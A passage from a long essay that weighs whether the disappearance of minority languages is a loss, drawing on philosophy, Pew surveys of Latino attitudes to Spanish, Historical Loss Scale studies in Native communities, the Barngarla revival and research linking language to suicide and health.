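The comparison bases a language's value on its long history, whereas Hale's example bases it on what speakers have created, and a language can have one without the other. Davis doubts a claim by a writer named Levi that nobody feels strongly about preserving invented languages, which would suggest that people value languages only as products of a certain kind of history. Esperanto is about 140 years old and has native speakers, a literature and a culture of its own. Damin is an even better counterexample. Hale thought it looked like an invention, and the Lardil attributed it to a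 legendary figure named Kalthad, but it would be hardly less impressive if someone did invent it.

The comparison with species is also imperfect in ways that affect what people should do. When a species dies out, its own members may have suffered, and other species that fed on it or depended on it may die too, whereas the disappearance of Dahalo does not endanger other languages in this way. Krauss pointed out in his 1992 essay that people can sometimes bring a language back, as they did with Hebrew, so a well-documented language need not be gone for good.

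### Keeping what already exists

A defender of language shift might accept that Dahalo had value but say that Swahili has as much. Swahili has poetry, jokes and a long history. If one language has replaced another of equal value, the world seems no poorer.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against this way of counting in "Rescuing Conservatism". He distinguished the amount of value in the world from the particular things that have it. If only the amount mattered, a museum should be willing to burn a good painting whenever that would let it acquire a slightly better one. Cohen thought that anyone willing to do this had failed to value the painting properly, because valuing something partly means wanting that particular thing to go on existing. He concluded that people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones.

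Cohen's argument explains how the end of Dahalo could be a loss even if every Dahalo family gained from it. It also explains why people mourn languages that die but not languages that might have developed and never did. Cohen also recognized that people can value a thing because of their own connection to it, as someone might treasure her father's worn-out watch. A Dahalo speaker's grandchild could have this kind of reason to care about Dahalo, in addition to the reason anyone has.

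But Cohen never claimed that we should always preserve existing things, and he did not want to preserve injustice. His reason for preserving things could easily matter less than two boys' schooling. It also applies to whatever valuable things exist at the time, and after three generations of English, Ellen's village has valuable English songs, nicknames and jokes. Cohen's argument therefore supports keeping a living language more strongly than it supports replacing English with the old one, though the villagers could avoid the conflict by learning the old language alongside English.

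### Weeping for Chaucer's English

In his August 2026 essay, Davis finds it appealing to compare languages to great works of art, as treasures worth keeping, but thinks the fact that languages never stay the same undermines the comparison. To make this point, he asks whether we should weep for Chaucer's English, which was a treasure too. He also asks whether we should put effort into reviving it, and says he means both as real questions.

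One answer is that Chaucer's English did not die in the way that Eyak did, because it has descendants. Biologists similarly speak of pseudoextinction when one species gradually evolves into another, since the earlier form disappears but its lineage continues. Patten's account of culture gives a parallel answer, since each generation of English speakers learned the language from the one before. If what deserves to last is a line of development, there is no need to mourn Chaucer's English.

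This answer requires giving up the idea that each language, as it exists at a particular time, is a treasure whose disappearance is a tragedy. Whatever was beautiful in the sound of fourteenth-century English has gone from everyday speech as completely as the sound of Eyak. Someone who mourns Eyak for its sounds and grammar alone should be a little sorry about Chaucer's English too, and perhaps that is the right reaction. Readers who love Chaucer may wish they could overhear a conversation in his London without thinking that anything terrible has happened since.

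Continuity is also a matter of degree, and the less of a language that passes into its successor, the more there is to regret. When Irish speakers took up English, they brought some of their grammar into it, and many people in Ireland still say "I'm after eating" to mean they have just eaten. Irish English descends from Chaucer's English, with some Irish ancestry. The great-grandchild has inherited much less.

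### What a recording keeps

People also have Chaucer's poems, and that may be the main reason hardly anyone grieves for his English. If so, good records of Dahalo or Eyak should make the loss of those languages less serious.

Records can keep much of what interests linguists. Hale gives an example from Hopi, a language of Arizona. A Hopi pronoun shows whether the speaker means one person or more than one. Some verbs, such as "run", show whether at most two people or at least three are acting. If the pronoun means "more than one" and the verb means "at most two", then exactly two people ran. Hopi speakers express three possibilities by combining two simple distinctions, which no one would have expected from English alone. A linguist can work this out from a handful of recorded sentences. Davis concludes that scientific interest is a strong reason to record and analyze a language but does not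 justify the much greater cost of maintaining a community of speakers. He also notes that relying on it would give priority to languages with unusual features over languages whose communities care about them most.

Stories may survive in translation, which Davis suggests can be a better way to preserve them, particularly if other people would enjoy them. Hale is less hopeful about verse and song, because some of it depends so closely on the sounds and grammar of one language that it could not exist without them. A recording can preserve such a song, but only people who learn the language will fully understand it. Davis mentions a young Chilean who taught himself Selk'nam, the language of his maternal ancestors, about forty years after its last native speaker died. If the records are good enough for someone to do that, much of the language's value survives even while no one uses it.

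A recording cannot add anything new to a language. Nobody will make up a pun in Eyak this year or find a new use for a Damin word. Hale realized how special Damin was when a colleague sent him a tape, and he then visited the men who still knew it. His description preserves the system's cleverness, but the men had used Damin with people to whom they owed a ritual debt, and nobody owed that debt once initiations ended.

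How much this matters depends on whether the value lay mainly in what speakers had already made or in their continuing to make things. Outsiders can save most of the value of what speakers have already made by paying for recordings while fluent speakers are alive, but speakers will go on making things in the language only if parents keep speaking it to their children. Outsiders who want that for the world's sake are asking those families to provide it, and should at least offer to pay for the schools and teachers that would let the children have the majority language too.

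## Do descendants really not feel the loss?

The case for letting a language disappear is easier to make if nobody alive misses it. Surveys can test whether people do, and much of the evidence comes from two groups in North America. Among Latinos in the United States, later generations consider Spanish less important. In several Native American and Canadian First Nations communities, however, children think about what their people have lost, including their language, about as often as adults do.

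### Spanish in the United States

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,029 Latino adults in August 2022. Mora and Lopez (2023), in *Latinos’ Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language*, report how many could hold a conversation in Spanish "pretty well" or better, and how important they thought it was for future generations of Latinos in the country to speak it:

| Respondent | Can converse in Spanish (%) | Extremely important (%) | At least somewhat important (%) |
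|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 93 | 42 | 92 |
| Second generation | 69 | 31 | 84 |
| Third generation or later | 34 | 13 | 68 |

Strong concern falls about as steeply as the ability to speak Spanish. Among respondents of any generation whose English was better than their Spanish, the share who answered "extremely important" was also 13 percent. People may care most about passing on a language they speak well themselves.

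Even so, two thirds of the third and later generations think Spanish matters at least somewhat. Saying so in a poll takes little effort, though, and few of them act on it. In Rumbaut's Los Angeles survey, nearly everyone with an immigrant grandparent but no immigrant parent preferred to speak English at home. And only 7 percent of the third and later generations told Pew that a person must speak Spanish to count as Latino.

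These answers show only indirectly whether anyone misses Spanish, because Pew asked about future generations. Someone might call Spanish extremely important because it helps people find work, without missing it themselves, while someone who wishes they had learned it might not think anyone else needs to. The generations in the survey also don't come from the same families. Some people in the last row have ancestors who lived in Texas before it joined the United States, and their views may not predict what the grandchildren of today's immigrants will think.

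### Missing a language and being shamed for lacking it

Pew also asked respondents who spoke little or no Spanish whether another Latino had made them feel bad about it, and 54 percent said yes. The figure was 52 percent in the second generation, with a margin of error of ten points, and 55 percent in later ones, so the experience shows no sign of fading.

Across a whole generation, being shamed for poor Spanish becomes more common with each generation, because more people can't speak it well. About 31 percent of the second generation can't converse well in Spanish, and about half of them have been shamed for it, or 16 percent of the generation. The same calculation gives 36 percent for the third and later generations, nearly three times the share who consider the future of Spanish extremely important.

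But someone can be ashamed of lacking a language without missing it. In 2023, a video spread online of a young Mexican American soccer fan struggling to answer a reporter's questions in Spanish, and strangers ridiculed his parents for not teaching him. He may have been embarrassed without ever having wanted to speak Spanish, and his discomfort would probably go away if the ridicule stopped. By contrast, a woman who wishes she had understood her grandmother's stories misses the language even if nobody has ever criticized her for not knowing it.

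Shame is unpleasant, so it counts against the claim that nobody alive minds the loss. It is less clear that it counts against language shift itself, because a defender of shift could blame the people doing the shaming, just as we blame the bullies and not the optician when children tease a boy about his glasses. That is a fair reply about the soccer fan, but it doesn't address the woman who misses her grandmother's stories.

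Shame also depends on having speakers around. Nearly 40 million Latinos in the United States speak Spanish at home, so those who don't speak it often meet people who expect them to. Eyak has no fluent speakers left, so nobody is likely to laugh at someone who speaks it badly. This kind of distress should therefore be most common partway through a language shift and become rare once the last speakers have died. Pew found that 45 percent of second-generation Latinos often hear friends or relatives joke about Latinos who speak Spanish badly, compared with 23 percent in later generations, which may be the beginning of that decline.

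### The Historical Loss Scale

Researchers who study Native communities have usually asked how often people think about what their people have lost. In the early 2000s the sociologist Les Whitbeck and his colleagues created the Historical Loss Scale from conversations with elders on two reservations in the American Midwest. It lists twelve losses since contact with Europeans, including land, language, traditional spiritual ways, family ties broken by boarding schools, and people who died early. Respondents say how often they think about each one, from "never" to "several times a day". A companion scale measures how often these losses cause reactions such as sadness, anger, shame or loss of sleep.

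Native Health News' *Measuring the Burden of Historical Trauma* summarizes three studies that used the scale. In the first, published in 2004, Whitbeck's team surveyed 143 parents aged 28 to 59 on reservations in the Midwest and reserves in Ontario. A third of them thought about the loss of their language at least once a day, and more than half did so at least once a week. They thought about some other losses even more often, and almost half thought daily about the effects of alcoholism. Fewer than a fifth said they never felt sad or angry about historical losses, more than a tenth said they often did, and a third sometimes felt that the losses were still happening.

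Whitbeck et al. (2009) then studied 459 children aged 11 to 13 from the same communities, along with their mothers or other female caretakers. About a fifth of the children thought about historical losses every day, a rate similar to the women's. Some children thought about the losses more often than their own parents did, but more children than adults said they never thought about them.

The researchers also checked whether the scale was merely measuring depression, and found that thinking about the losses was related to depression but distinct from it. Children who thought more often about the losses had more depressive symptoms, even after the researchers accounted for family circumstances, discrimination and recent bad experiences.

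In the third study, Cindy Ehlers and her colleagues (2013) surveyed 306 people aged 18 to 70 on eight neighboring reservations in Southern California. The respondents thought about historical losses less often than the Midwesterners did, but those under 30 did so about as often as older people. The researchers concluded that such thoughts did not seem to be fading among the young.

Finding out whether people stop thinking about the losses as they grow up requires following the same people over time, not comparing age groups at one time. *The Historical Loss Scale* (Armenta, Whitbeck and Habecker, 2016) followed more than 600 adolescents from one cultural group between the ages of about 12 and 17. On average, they did not think about the losses less often as they got older. Those who thought about the losses more often tended to become more anxious by the next interview, but anxiety did not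 predict later thoughts of loss. This makes it less likely that anxious teenagers were simply more inclined to brood about history.

However, the average was low, equivalent to about once a year or "only at special times", though individual answers varied widely. The averages at different ages are not strictly comparable because, under agreements with tribal councils, the team first used the scale in only one of the seven communities and added the others later. Adolescents' scores at 12 were weakly related to their scores at 17, with a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some young people evidently started thinking about the losses while others stopped, even though the average barely changed.

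### What a daily thought means

People can think often about a loss without being distressed by it. Someone who teaches her people's language may think about its decline every day and still enjoy her work. Armenta and colleagues acknowledge that the scale does not measure how people feel about their thoughts, though they expect the thoughts and feelings to be closely related. The California results suggest that they do not always go together. People who identified more strongly with the American Indian way of life thought about losses more often but did not score higher on emotional reactions. People who were unmarried or had incomes below $20,000 scored higher on both.

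The wording may also influence the answers. Interviewers tell respondents, "Our people have experienced many losses", before reading out the list. A teenager who had never considered the decline of the language a loss therefore hears that it is one before she answers. She can still say that she never thinks about it, but the researchers can't tell from that answer whether she already knew about the decline and doesn't mind, or has only just learned of it.

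These children are also different from the great-grandchild of a last speaker. Many of the losses on the list, including early deaths and the effects of alcoholism, were still happening around them. Whitbeck's team rejected the idea that the losses were historical in the sense of being over. If a language still has elderly speakers, a child who thinks about its decline may be worrying about something she can see happening, and that worry is little evidence of how her great-grandchildren will feel.

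Interviews can come closer to showing what people feel. The anthropologist Teresa McCarty and her colleagues interviewed 168 adults and 62 young people in a project covering seven school sites and five Native American languages. According to the School for Advanced Research's profile *Teresa L. McCarty*, she was surprised by how well some students understood their people's history and the place of language loss in it.

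Kuo, Jasczynski and colleagues (2023), in *I Need to Get My Culture Back*, interviewed ten girls and young women of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander ancestry. All had taken part in a sexual health program in Hawaiʻi for young people who were homeless or at risk of it. The participants described feeling estranged from their ancestral cultures and suggested adding language, hula and work on the land to the program. The sample is tiny, and the interviewers had asked whether the program should include more of the participants' culture. But the study shows that people can miss a culture they feel they never properly had. Dorian predicted this kind of regret in her answer to Ladefoged.

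### Talking about it

People can't mind a loss they have never heard of. Armenta and colleagues write that awareness is the only precondition for thinking about historical loss, and that this awareness is widespread among Native people, especially on reservations. Elsewhere, awareness may depend more on who a person talks to.

Kennedy, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Social Networks, Cultural Pride, and Historical Loss*, studied 150 Native Americans aged 18 to 25 who lived away from reservations. Each participant listed up to 15 people they had talked with most in the previous three months, and said which of them they had recently talked to about being Native. Participants who had discussed it with a larger share of their list thought about historical losses more often. Each additional tenth of the list went with a rise of 0.13 points on a six-point scale of how often they thought about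 the losses. Someone who had discussed being Native with everyone on their list would therefore be expected to score 1.3 points higher than someone who had discussed it with no one, which is more than the difference between weekly and daily.

Nothing else in the final analysis clearly affected how often participants thought about the losses, including speaking a tribal language at home or being born on a reservation. The same conversations were also associated with greater pride in being Native and a stronger sense of belonging.

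The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they could not tell whether conversations make people think about the losses or people who already think about them start more conversations. Two programs provide some evidence that talk can come first. *Ke ala i ka Mauliola*, a paper on Native Hawaiian youth, describes one in which the researcher Maria Yellow Horse Brave Heart taught 45 Lakota service providers and community leaders about historical trauma. They became more aware of it and felt more grief, which then eased as they shared the experience with other Lakota. Kennedy and colleagues mention another program, after which participants thought about historical losses more often for a while but not six months later. So people may start to feel a loss because someone teaches them about it, and the effect may fade.

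Evidence suggests that people who have kept more of their culture feel its loss more. *A Cautionary Tale* (Walls, Whitbeck and Armenta, 2016) cites earlier studies in which people who were more involved in Native culture thought about its losses more often. In the paper's own data on 569 adolescents and 563 of their adult caregivers, those who took part in more traditional spiritual activities were more distressed on several measures. Much of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for discrimination and thoughts of historical loss. One possible explanation is that people who know a ceremony well are more able to notice when parts of it, such as songs, are missing.

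If descendants feel a loss only after learning about it, defenders of language shift could say that the teaching caused the unhappiness. Nagel's example of the betrayed man suggests that the loss itself could be the harm, even before descendants learn about it. He too is unhappy only once someone tells him, but few people would say that the person who told him harmed him. The survey results fit both interpretations equally well.

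### The people who drop out

Pew's figures on how Latinos view Spanish leave out descendants who don't identify as Latino. For example, a man with one grandmother from Guadalajara might never have thought of himself as Latino and tell a pollster that he isn't. Pew would then not count his views on Spanish, even if he is the kind of descendant this section is about, one who feels nothing about the loss of the language.

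Some descendants of immigrants stop identifying with their ancestors' ethnic group, which the economists Brian Duncan and Stephen Trejo call ethnic attrition. In a 2011 paper, they used a US government survey that recorded where people's parents were born to find children with grandparents born in Mexico. About 30 percent of these third-generation children were not identified as Mexican by their families. Most of those children came from mixed marriages. They tended to do better in school than the children who were identified as Mexican, so surveys that rely on ethnic identification underestimate how much progress Mexican American families have made.

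Such surveys probably also overestimate how much descendants care about Spanish. Mora and Lopez found that Latinos who considered their identity very important were more likely to want future generations to speak Spanish. People who have given up the identity presumably care less on average.

A 2017 Pew report gives an idea of how much this could matter. It estimated that 77 percent of third-generation adults with Latino ancestry called themselves Hispanic or Latino, and only half of those in the fourth generation or later. If none of the others considered it even somewhat important for future generations to speak Spanish, the 13 percent in the table who considered it extremely important would fall to between 7 and 10 percent of everyone with Latino ancestry in those generations. The 68 percent who considered it at least somewhat important would fall to between 34 and 52 percent. These are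 minimum figures, since some people who drop the label may still care. But they mean that perhaps a majority of later descendants attach little importance to the language, compared with less than a third in the published survey.

Studies of Native communities have a similar problem. Armenta and colleagues recruited children who were enrolled members of a tribe and lived on or near a reservation. Nearly 80 percent of the families they contacted agreed to take part, so the results should represent those communities well, but they are much weaker evidence about descendants elsewhere. According to Kennedy and colleagues, more than 87 percent of Native people in the United States live outside reservations, and that figure leaves out descendants who no longer call themselves Native.

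Kennedy's participants lived away from reservations but had answered advertisements for a program built around Native traditions. On average, they thought about historical losses more than once a week, far more often than the teenagers on reservations did. Young people who rarely think about being Native had little reason to answer the advertisement, so we can't conclude from this difference that people in cities feel the loss more keenly.

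The selection is easy to see in a study of Hawaiian homesteads, land that Congress set aside in 1921 for people with enough Native Hawaiian ancestry. Antonio, Keaulana and colleagues (2024), in *A psychometric analysis of the adapted historical loss scale*, collected completed surveys from 512 people and excluded the 21 who did not identify as Hawaiian. The other 491 thought about the declining use of the Hawaiian language about once a month on average. Some of the 21 may have been spouses with no Hawaiian ancestry, so excluding them was reasonable in a study of Native Hawaiians. But if any were descendants who had stopped considering themselves Hawaiian, their answers would have been especially useful for learning whether the loss can go unfelt.

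Some people move in the opposite direction. Since the 1960s, the number of Americans who call themselves American Indian in the census has grown much faster than births could explain, because many people with Native ancestry have begun to claim it. People who have just discovered their ancestry may feel the loss of its language and culture strongly. A survey of the group could then find steady or rising concern even if most descendants felt none.

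### Grandchildren who want it back

The best-known claim that descendants do come to miss what their families gave up comes from a 1937 talk by the historian Marcus Lee Hansen to the Augustana Historical Society, a Swedish American group in Illinois. Hansen argued that immigrants' children try to escape their parents' language and customs because other Americans mock them, but that the grandchildren feel secure enough to take an interest in them. In his words, "what the son wishes to forget the grandson wishes to remember."

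Hansen was speaking to people who had joined a society to study their ancestors' history, and they may not have been typical of immigrants' grandchildren. His claim does not fit Pew's figures as a general rule about language, since the third and later generations care less about the future of Spanish than the second does, but it may still be true of a minority. He was also talking about interest in a heritage, and someone can enjoy reading about Swedish settlers without wishing she spoke Swedish.

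In 1979 the sociologist Herbert Gans gave a less hopeful account of this interest. He argued that later generations had mostly kept what he called symbolic ethnicity, a pride in their origins that they could feel "without having to be incorporated in everyday behavior". They might cook the old dishes at holidays, visit the old country or march in a parade. These are enjoyable and take little time, whereas learning a language takes years and is of little use if nobody else in the family speaks it.

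Gans's account explains how someone can be attached to her origins without missing the language. If a woman wants to feel Irish on St. Patrick's Day and a parade is enough, she has what she wants without speaking Irish. The account would also explain why many more of Pew's later-generation respondents call Spanish somewhat important than extremely important.

But Gans was writing mainly about the descendants of European immigrants. The sociologist Mary Waters interviewed such people for *Ethnic Options* (1990) and found that they could choose when to be Irish or Italian, and which ancestors to count. She pointed out that Americans who are classified by race have much less choice. A Native teenager who gets followed around a store by a shop assistant can't decide to be Native only at holidays. Her people's history may help explain how strangers treat her, which gives her a reason to think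 about it that most Irish Americans no longer have.

Some descendants also go well beyond symbols. A few communities have started speaking languages that had been dormant for generations, and the people who revived them must have wanted them back very much. But these people are usually a small part of the community, and we cannot infer from their determination how the others feel.

### What keeps a loss felt

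Younger adults in California thought about historical losses at least as much as older ones did, so time alone does not seem to make people stop caring. There is better evidence that conversation matters, though it comes mainly from one survey of volunteers and two short programs. Descendants are also probably more likely to feel a loss if they know people who still speak the language, if outsiders keep treating them as members of the group, or if other losses, such as early deaths, continue.

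Native communities on reservations often meet all of these conditions. A Latino family three generations after immigration may meet only some of them, and its language is not in danger of dying out. The two groups also differ in how much choice they had in changing languages. Because they differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which condition matters most. The researchers also asked them different questions, so even the contrast between fading and lasting concern may be smaller than it looks.

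A better study would select people by ancestry instead of identity. Researchers could start with an old census or school register that listed the speakers of a language, and trace as many of their descendants as possible, including those who no longer identify with the group. The sociologists Edward Telles and Vilma Ortiz did something similar for *Generations of Exclusion* (2008). They tracked down Mexican Americans whom other researchers had interviewed in Los Angeles and San Antonio in the 1960s, and interviewed them and many of their children.

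The interviewers should not mention loss at the start. They could first ask what people know about their ancestors and what they wish had been different about their upbringing, and see whether anyone brings up the language. They would then ask whether people wish they could speak it and, separately, whether anyone has made them feel bad for not speaking it. Offering free lessons would help distinguish people who would make some effort to learn the language from those who only like the idea, though a busy parent might turn down lessons in a language she misses.

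To test whether descendants feel no loss because they know little about the language, the researchers could choose half of them at random and tell them about it, play them recordings and introduce them to any remaining speakers. The researchers would interview everyone again a year later, when any passing effect should have faded. Since thoughts of historical loss can make people anxious, they would need to warn participants and offer support. To study the effects of discrimination or of having a grandmother who spoke the language, which cannot be assigned at random, they could compare branches of the same family that differed in these ways.

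The claim that descendants do not feel the loss would be much stronger if most of them heard the recordings, learned what their ancestors had spoken and still did not miss it a year later. If many of them had begun to miss it, their earlier contentment would have depended partly on not knowing what they lacked. That would weaken any argument that relies on descendants' own judgment to show that they are not deprived.

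## What happens when a lost language is brought back

Some descendants have begun to speak an ancestral language that nobody had spoken for decades. If a woman who was content without the language is clearly better off after learning some of it, she may have been missing something without noticing. Comparing her life with and without the language also avoids the non-identity problem, because she exists whether or not she learns it.

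### The Barngarla of South Australia

The Barngarla are an Aboriginal people of the Eyre Peninsula. In the 1840s a German missionary, Clamor Schürmann, compiled a dictionary of their language. According to Eureka Street's *How to revive a language*, he recorded 3,500 words, which is a good starting point, since 3,000 words are enough to understand 90 percent of everyday English.

Over the following century, families stopped passing the language on. *Language Breathes Life* (Sivak, Westhead et al., 2019) attributes this to assimilation policies, especially the forced removal of children, who grew up away from the relatives who could have taught them. By the 1960s the language was dormant.

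In 2011 Ghil'ad Zuckermann, an Israeli linguist at the University of Adelaide, invited five Barngarla people to his office and asked whether he could help. "We have been waiting for you for 50 years," they told him. Workshops based on Schürmann's dictionary followed in Port Augusta and Port Lincoln. Anna Goldsworthy's *Voices of the land* (2014) describes a class in which four generations sat around one table and learned that *yaloo* means "white". An elder, Harry Dare, was wearing a beanie. Schürmann presumably had no word for that, but the class could call it a *ganoo-ganoo moona*, a "warm and sheltered hat".

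Sivak and colleagues interviewed 16 Barngarla people in late 2017, after about five years of this work. The three who were over 50 all belonged to the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal people whom governments took from their families as children. Several participants said something had been missing from their lives. One had grown up with brothers and sisters but felt unable to talk to them properly, because "All I had was English."

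Another participant's loss was closer to being unfelt. This person had known they were Aboriginal, but not which people they came from or that those people had a language. When they found out, "it was like my other half came in." The participant can't have missed Barngarla itself, but may still have missed something vaguer, such as knowing where their family was from.

The participants were far from fluent. One said that language had done a lot for them "although I still don't know how to speak it." This person benefited without being able to make the finely shaded jokes and pleas that Nowak thinks last speakers lose. Much of the benefit seems to have come from getting together. One participant said that relatives usually met only at funerals, and the classes gave them another reason to gather. Another said they were a lot happier, and credited being on their own land, having their family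 around them and learning the language. Others wanted to honor dead elders who had hoped for the revival, which is a reason to attend whether or not the classes make anyone happier.

These interviews are good evidence of what enthusiastic learners value, but weak evidence of how much the classes helped. Community members working on the project recruited whoever was convenient, so the 16 people interviewed were unlikely to include anyone who had tried one class and found it dull. The researchers were also looking for benefits, because they wanted to build a questionnaire from them. People who have found something they love often look back on their earlier lives as incomplete, whether or not they felt that way at the time.

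The questionnaire was for a larger study. In November 2016, the project won a five-year national research grant of A$1.1 million, according to TheMHS, an Australian mental health network. The team planned to track the mental health of people in the language program and compare it with that of other Aboriginal people on the peninsula. The University of Adelaide's *A world-first in language reclamation* (2018) reported that, anecdotally, the revival had restored some people's will to live, and that full results were expected in 2021. The team does not appear to have published them, so the evidence from the best-known attempt to measure how a revived language affects people's well-being still comes from interviews.

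### A count of 145 results

*Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization* (Whalen, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews 130 publications from the Americas, Australia and New Zealand on the health of people who speak or learn an Indigenous language. The review defines health broadly, including school results and arrests as well as illness. Whalen and colleagues scored each result as positive, neutral or negative, depending on whether people who used the language did better, the same or worse. They counted mixed results, such as a benefit for women and a harm for men, as neutral.

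| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and personal accounts | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistics on mental health and suicide | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Other statistics | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| All results | 90 | 24 | 31 |

Overall, 62 percent of the results were positive. For mental health and suicide, the share was 79 percent, and all 19 of those results were statistical, so none came from interviews like the Barngarla ones. Outside mental health, only half of the statistical results were positive. Almost all of the interview results were positive, but Whalen and colleagues acknowledge that people whom a language class did not help may be harder to find.

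A count like this gives a small survey the same weight as a national census, and 15 positive results do not show how large the benefit was. It also combines studies of people who had always spoken their language with studies of people who were learning it, and only the studies of learners can show what happens when someone gets a language back.

Poverty complicates this evidence but does not clearly weaken it. People who speak Indigenous languages are often poorer than their neighbors, and poverty is bad for health. All nine of the negative statistical results on general health came from studies that mentioned this link. Whalen and colleagues argue that poverty also makes the positive results more impressive, since the speakers did well despite it. That is reasonable, but speakers may also have other advantages, such as living among relatives or eating more traditional food.

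Many of the negative results on schooling came from testing children in English or Spanish when their first language was an Indigenous one. But students who learned Hawaiian or Myaamia, a once dormant language of the American Midwest, as a second language did better in English than students who used only English. This suggests at least that lessons in an ancestral language do not necessarily hold a child back, although parents who choose such lessons may also give their children other kinds of help.

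### Language and youth suicide in British Columbia

The most cited figures on language and mental health come from a 2007 study by Darcy Hallett, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde. British Columbia has about 200 First Nations communities, which the Canadian government calls bands. The researchers compared youth suicide rates in bands where at least half the members said they could hold a conversation in an Aboriginal language with rates in the other bands. The yearly rate was 13 per 100,000 young people in the bands with more speakers and about 97 in the others.

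The difference is very large, but the first figure is based on a small number of young people. *What is language for us?* quotes the researchers as writing that youth suicide "effectively dropped to zero" in "those few communities" where at least half the members knew the language. A single death in six years among 1,300 young people would produce a rate of 13 per 100,000.

Chandler and Lalonde had been studying suicide in these bands since the 1990s. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, they warn that many bands are so small that one or two suicides give them a very high rate. More than half the bands had no youth suicides between 1987 and 1992, and some of these were probably lucky. Luck cannot explain everything, though, because generally the same bands had none between 1993 and 2000.

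The figures are for bands, not individuals, so they don't show whether the young people who died spoke the language, or whether those who spoke it were safer than their friends who didn't. A band where half the members can still hold a conversation in its language has also kept that language, not revived it. The study suggests that young people do better in communities that have kept their languages, but it can't show that they would do better if a community got one back.

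### Healthier communities may keep their languages better

Chandler and Lalonde's other findings suggest another explanation. They had already identified several features of bands with low suicide rates, such as self-government, a history of claiming title to their land, and control over their own schools, health care and police. Bands with every feature they identified had no youth suicides. The features tended to occur together, and nearly every self-governing band had at least five of the others.

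A band that runs its own school can teach its language there, and it may also be better at looking after teenagers in trouble, so language could be associated with a low suicide rate without causing it. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, point out that Chandler and Lalonde's original measures may have captured self-government as much as culture. But culture could also contribute to self-government. The ten Cree and Blackfoot leaders they interviewed thought that a people's ability to govern itself came from its culture and was worth little without it. Eisen notes in *Language is medicine* that, in a separate analysis, language knowledge predicted youth suicide more strongly than the other cultural factors did, which is some evidence that it is more than a sign of self-government. But statistics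 can't cleanly separate the effects of features that occur together in fewer than 200 small communities.

Poverty seems a less likely explanation. Chandler and Lalonde ranked the bands by measures such as unemployment, crowding and education, which they admit were rough, and found almost no relation to suicide (a correlation of 0.11). Griffith University's *Indigenous languages and cultural connection may help lower First Nations young peoples* (2021) describes a similar pattern in Queensland, where suicide rates among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people aged 15 to 24 were lower in areas with stronger cultural connection, even among the most disadvantaged.

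In research on physical illness, knowing a language can be a sign of something else that affects health. Oster and colleagues compared 31 First Nations in Alberta, where the share of people with diabetes ranged from 1.2 to 18.3 percent. Communities where more people knew their language had less diabetes, even after the researchers adjusted for social and economic differences. Knowing Cree seems unlikely to prevent diabetes by itself. Community leaders suggested that people who keep up their culture hunt, fish and trap, and so get more exercise and eat less store-bought food.

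Eisen describes a similar case from Utopia, a remote area of central Australia where 88 percent of people speak Alyawarr. A ten-year study of 296 residents found less heart disease than in comparable Aboriginal communities. Utopia also had little alcohol, a better diet and unusual independence. Its people had regained title to their land in 1980.

The benefit of speaking a language may also depend on who else speaks it. The Australian National University's *CASS study finds strong link between place, language and wellbeing* describes a study by Yonatan Dinku and his colleagues, which found that speakers of Indigenous languages had higher well-being in places where those languages were dominant. Where most people spoke English, speakers of Indigenous languages were more distressed, perhaps because of isolation or discrimination. A descendant who revives a dormant language will almost always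 live where most people speak English. The study concerns people who already speak an Indigenous language and may have moved away from home, so it doesn't show that classes would make anyone unhappy. But it is a reason not to assume that what is true of Utopia would be true of a family in Port Augusta.

### Volunteers and company

Studies of learners avoid some of these problems but raise others. People who sign up for a class in their ancestral language usually want the language already, and many feel its loss. The Historical Loss Scale might have measured that feeling if anyone had given it to them before the class. If the class relieves the feeling, it has helped them, but a great-grandchild who never thinks about the language has no such feeling to relieve.

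Wanting to learn a language can also improve a person's health before the learning starts. Whalen and colleagues mention a woman who decided not to drink for four years because she wanted to be a good language learner. Her health improved before she began the program. Her ancestral language mattered enough to her to give her a reason to stop, but another goal, such as training for a marathon, might have done the same for someone else.

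Almost any shared project brings people together and gives them something to look forward to and a skill to improve. A choir or a football club might have done as much for some of the Barngarla participants. But it may well be true that relatives whom the government had scattered came together because the language was theirs, and would not have done so for just any activity. That would make the language valuable as a reason to meet, and a different reason might have worked too. Whalen and colleagues expect that adding language to a cultural program would bring a large extra benefit, but they found no study comparing such programs with and without it.

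### A comparison that could settle it

Researchers could find out by choosing at random which towns get language classes first. If a dozen towns with histories like that of the Barngarla wanted classes, they could draw lots for the year their classes began, and every town would eventually get them. Towns still waiting would get another activity, such as a painting group or a garden, with the same weekly hours, free lunches and transport, also led by elders. Everyone would answer the same questions about their mood, friendships and health at the start and again each year, and the questions would not mention language.

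If people in the language towns improved more than people in the painting towns, some of the improvement would be due to the language itself. If both groups improved equally, spending time with other people probably helped. A third group could join their relatives in learning Indonesian, which many Australian schools teach. That would show whether the benefit came from learning an ancestral language or from learning any language together.

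The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose the classes moved an average person from the middle of the range of well-being to above 62 percent of people. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 175 people in each group, or more if they assigned whole towns rather than individuals. They could not use suicide as the measure because, even at the higher rate in British Columbia, they would expect only one death every six years in a group that size.

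Other difficulties are practical. Elders who run a painting group may well teach the names of the things people paint, so the painters would learn some of the language too. Communities may also object to a lottery deciding when they can learn a language they consider their own. A committee of Barngarla people oversees the research on their revival, and any such trial would need similar consent. Eisen notes that random sampling is difficult for programs designed around one community. Staggered starts are easier to accept than a permanent control group, and few programs have enough teachers to start everywhere at once anyway.

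### People who never ask for the language

Such a trial would still tell us mainly about people who wanted classes. To learn about the others, researchers could invite a random half of all the descendants they can trace, including those who have shown no interest. They could offer a free place, a lift and a visit from a cousin who already goes. They would then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they came. Any difference would be due to the people who went because they were invited. The trial would not show how classes would affect those who turned down every invitation.

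If people who had been indifferent joined a language revival, stayed and were better off for it, their earlier contentment would have been a poor guide to what they lacked. But that would not show that their indifferent neighbors were harmed too. Adults who join a church or take up rowing often say that something had been missing from their lives, but hardly anyone concludes that everyone who never rows is worse off. Those people may have found the same good elsewhere, or might not enjoy rowing.

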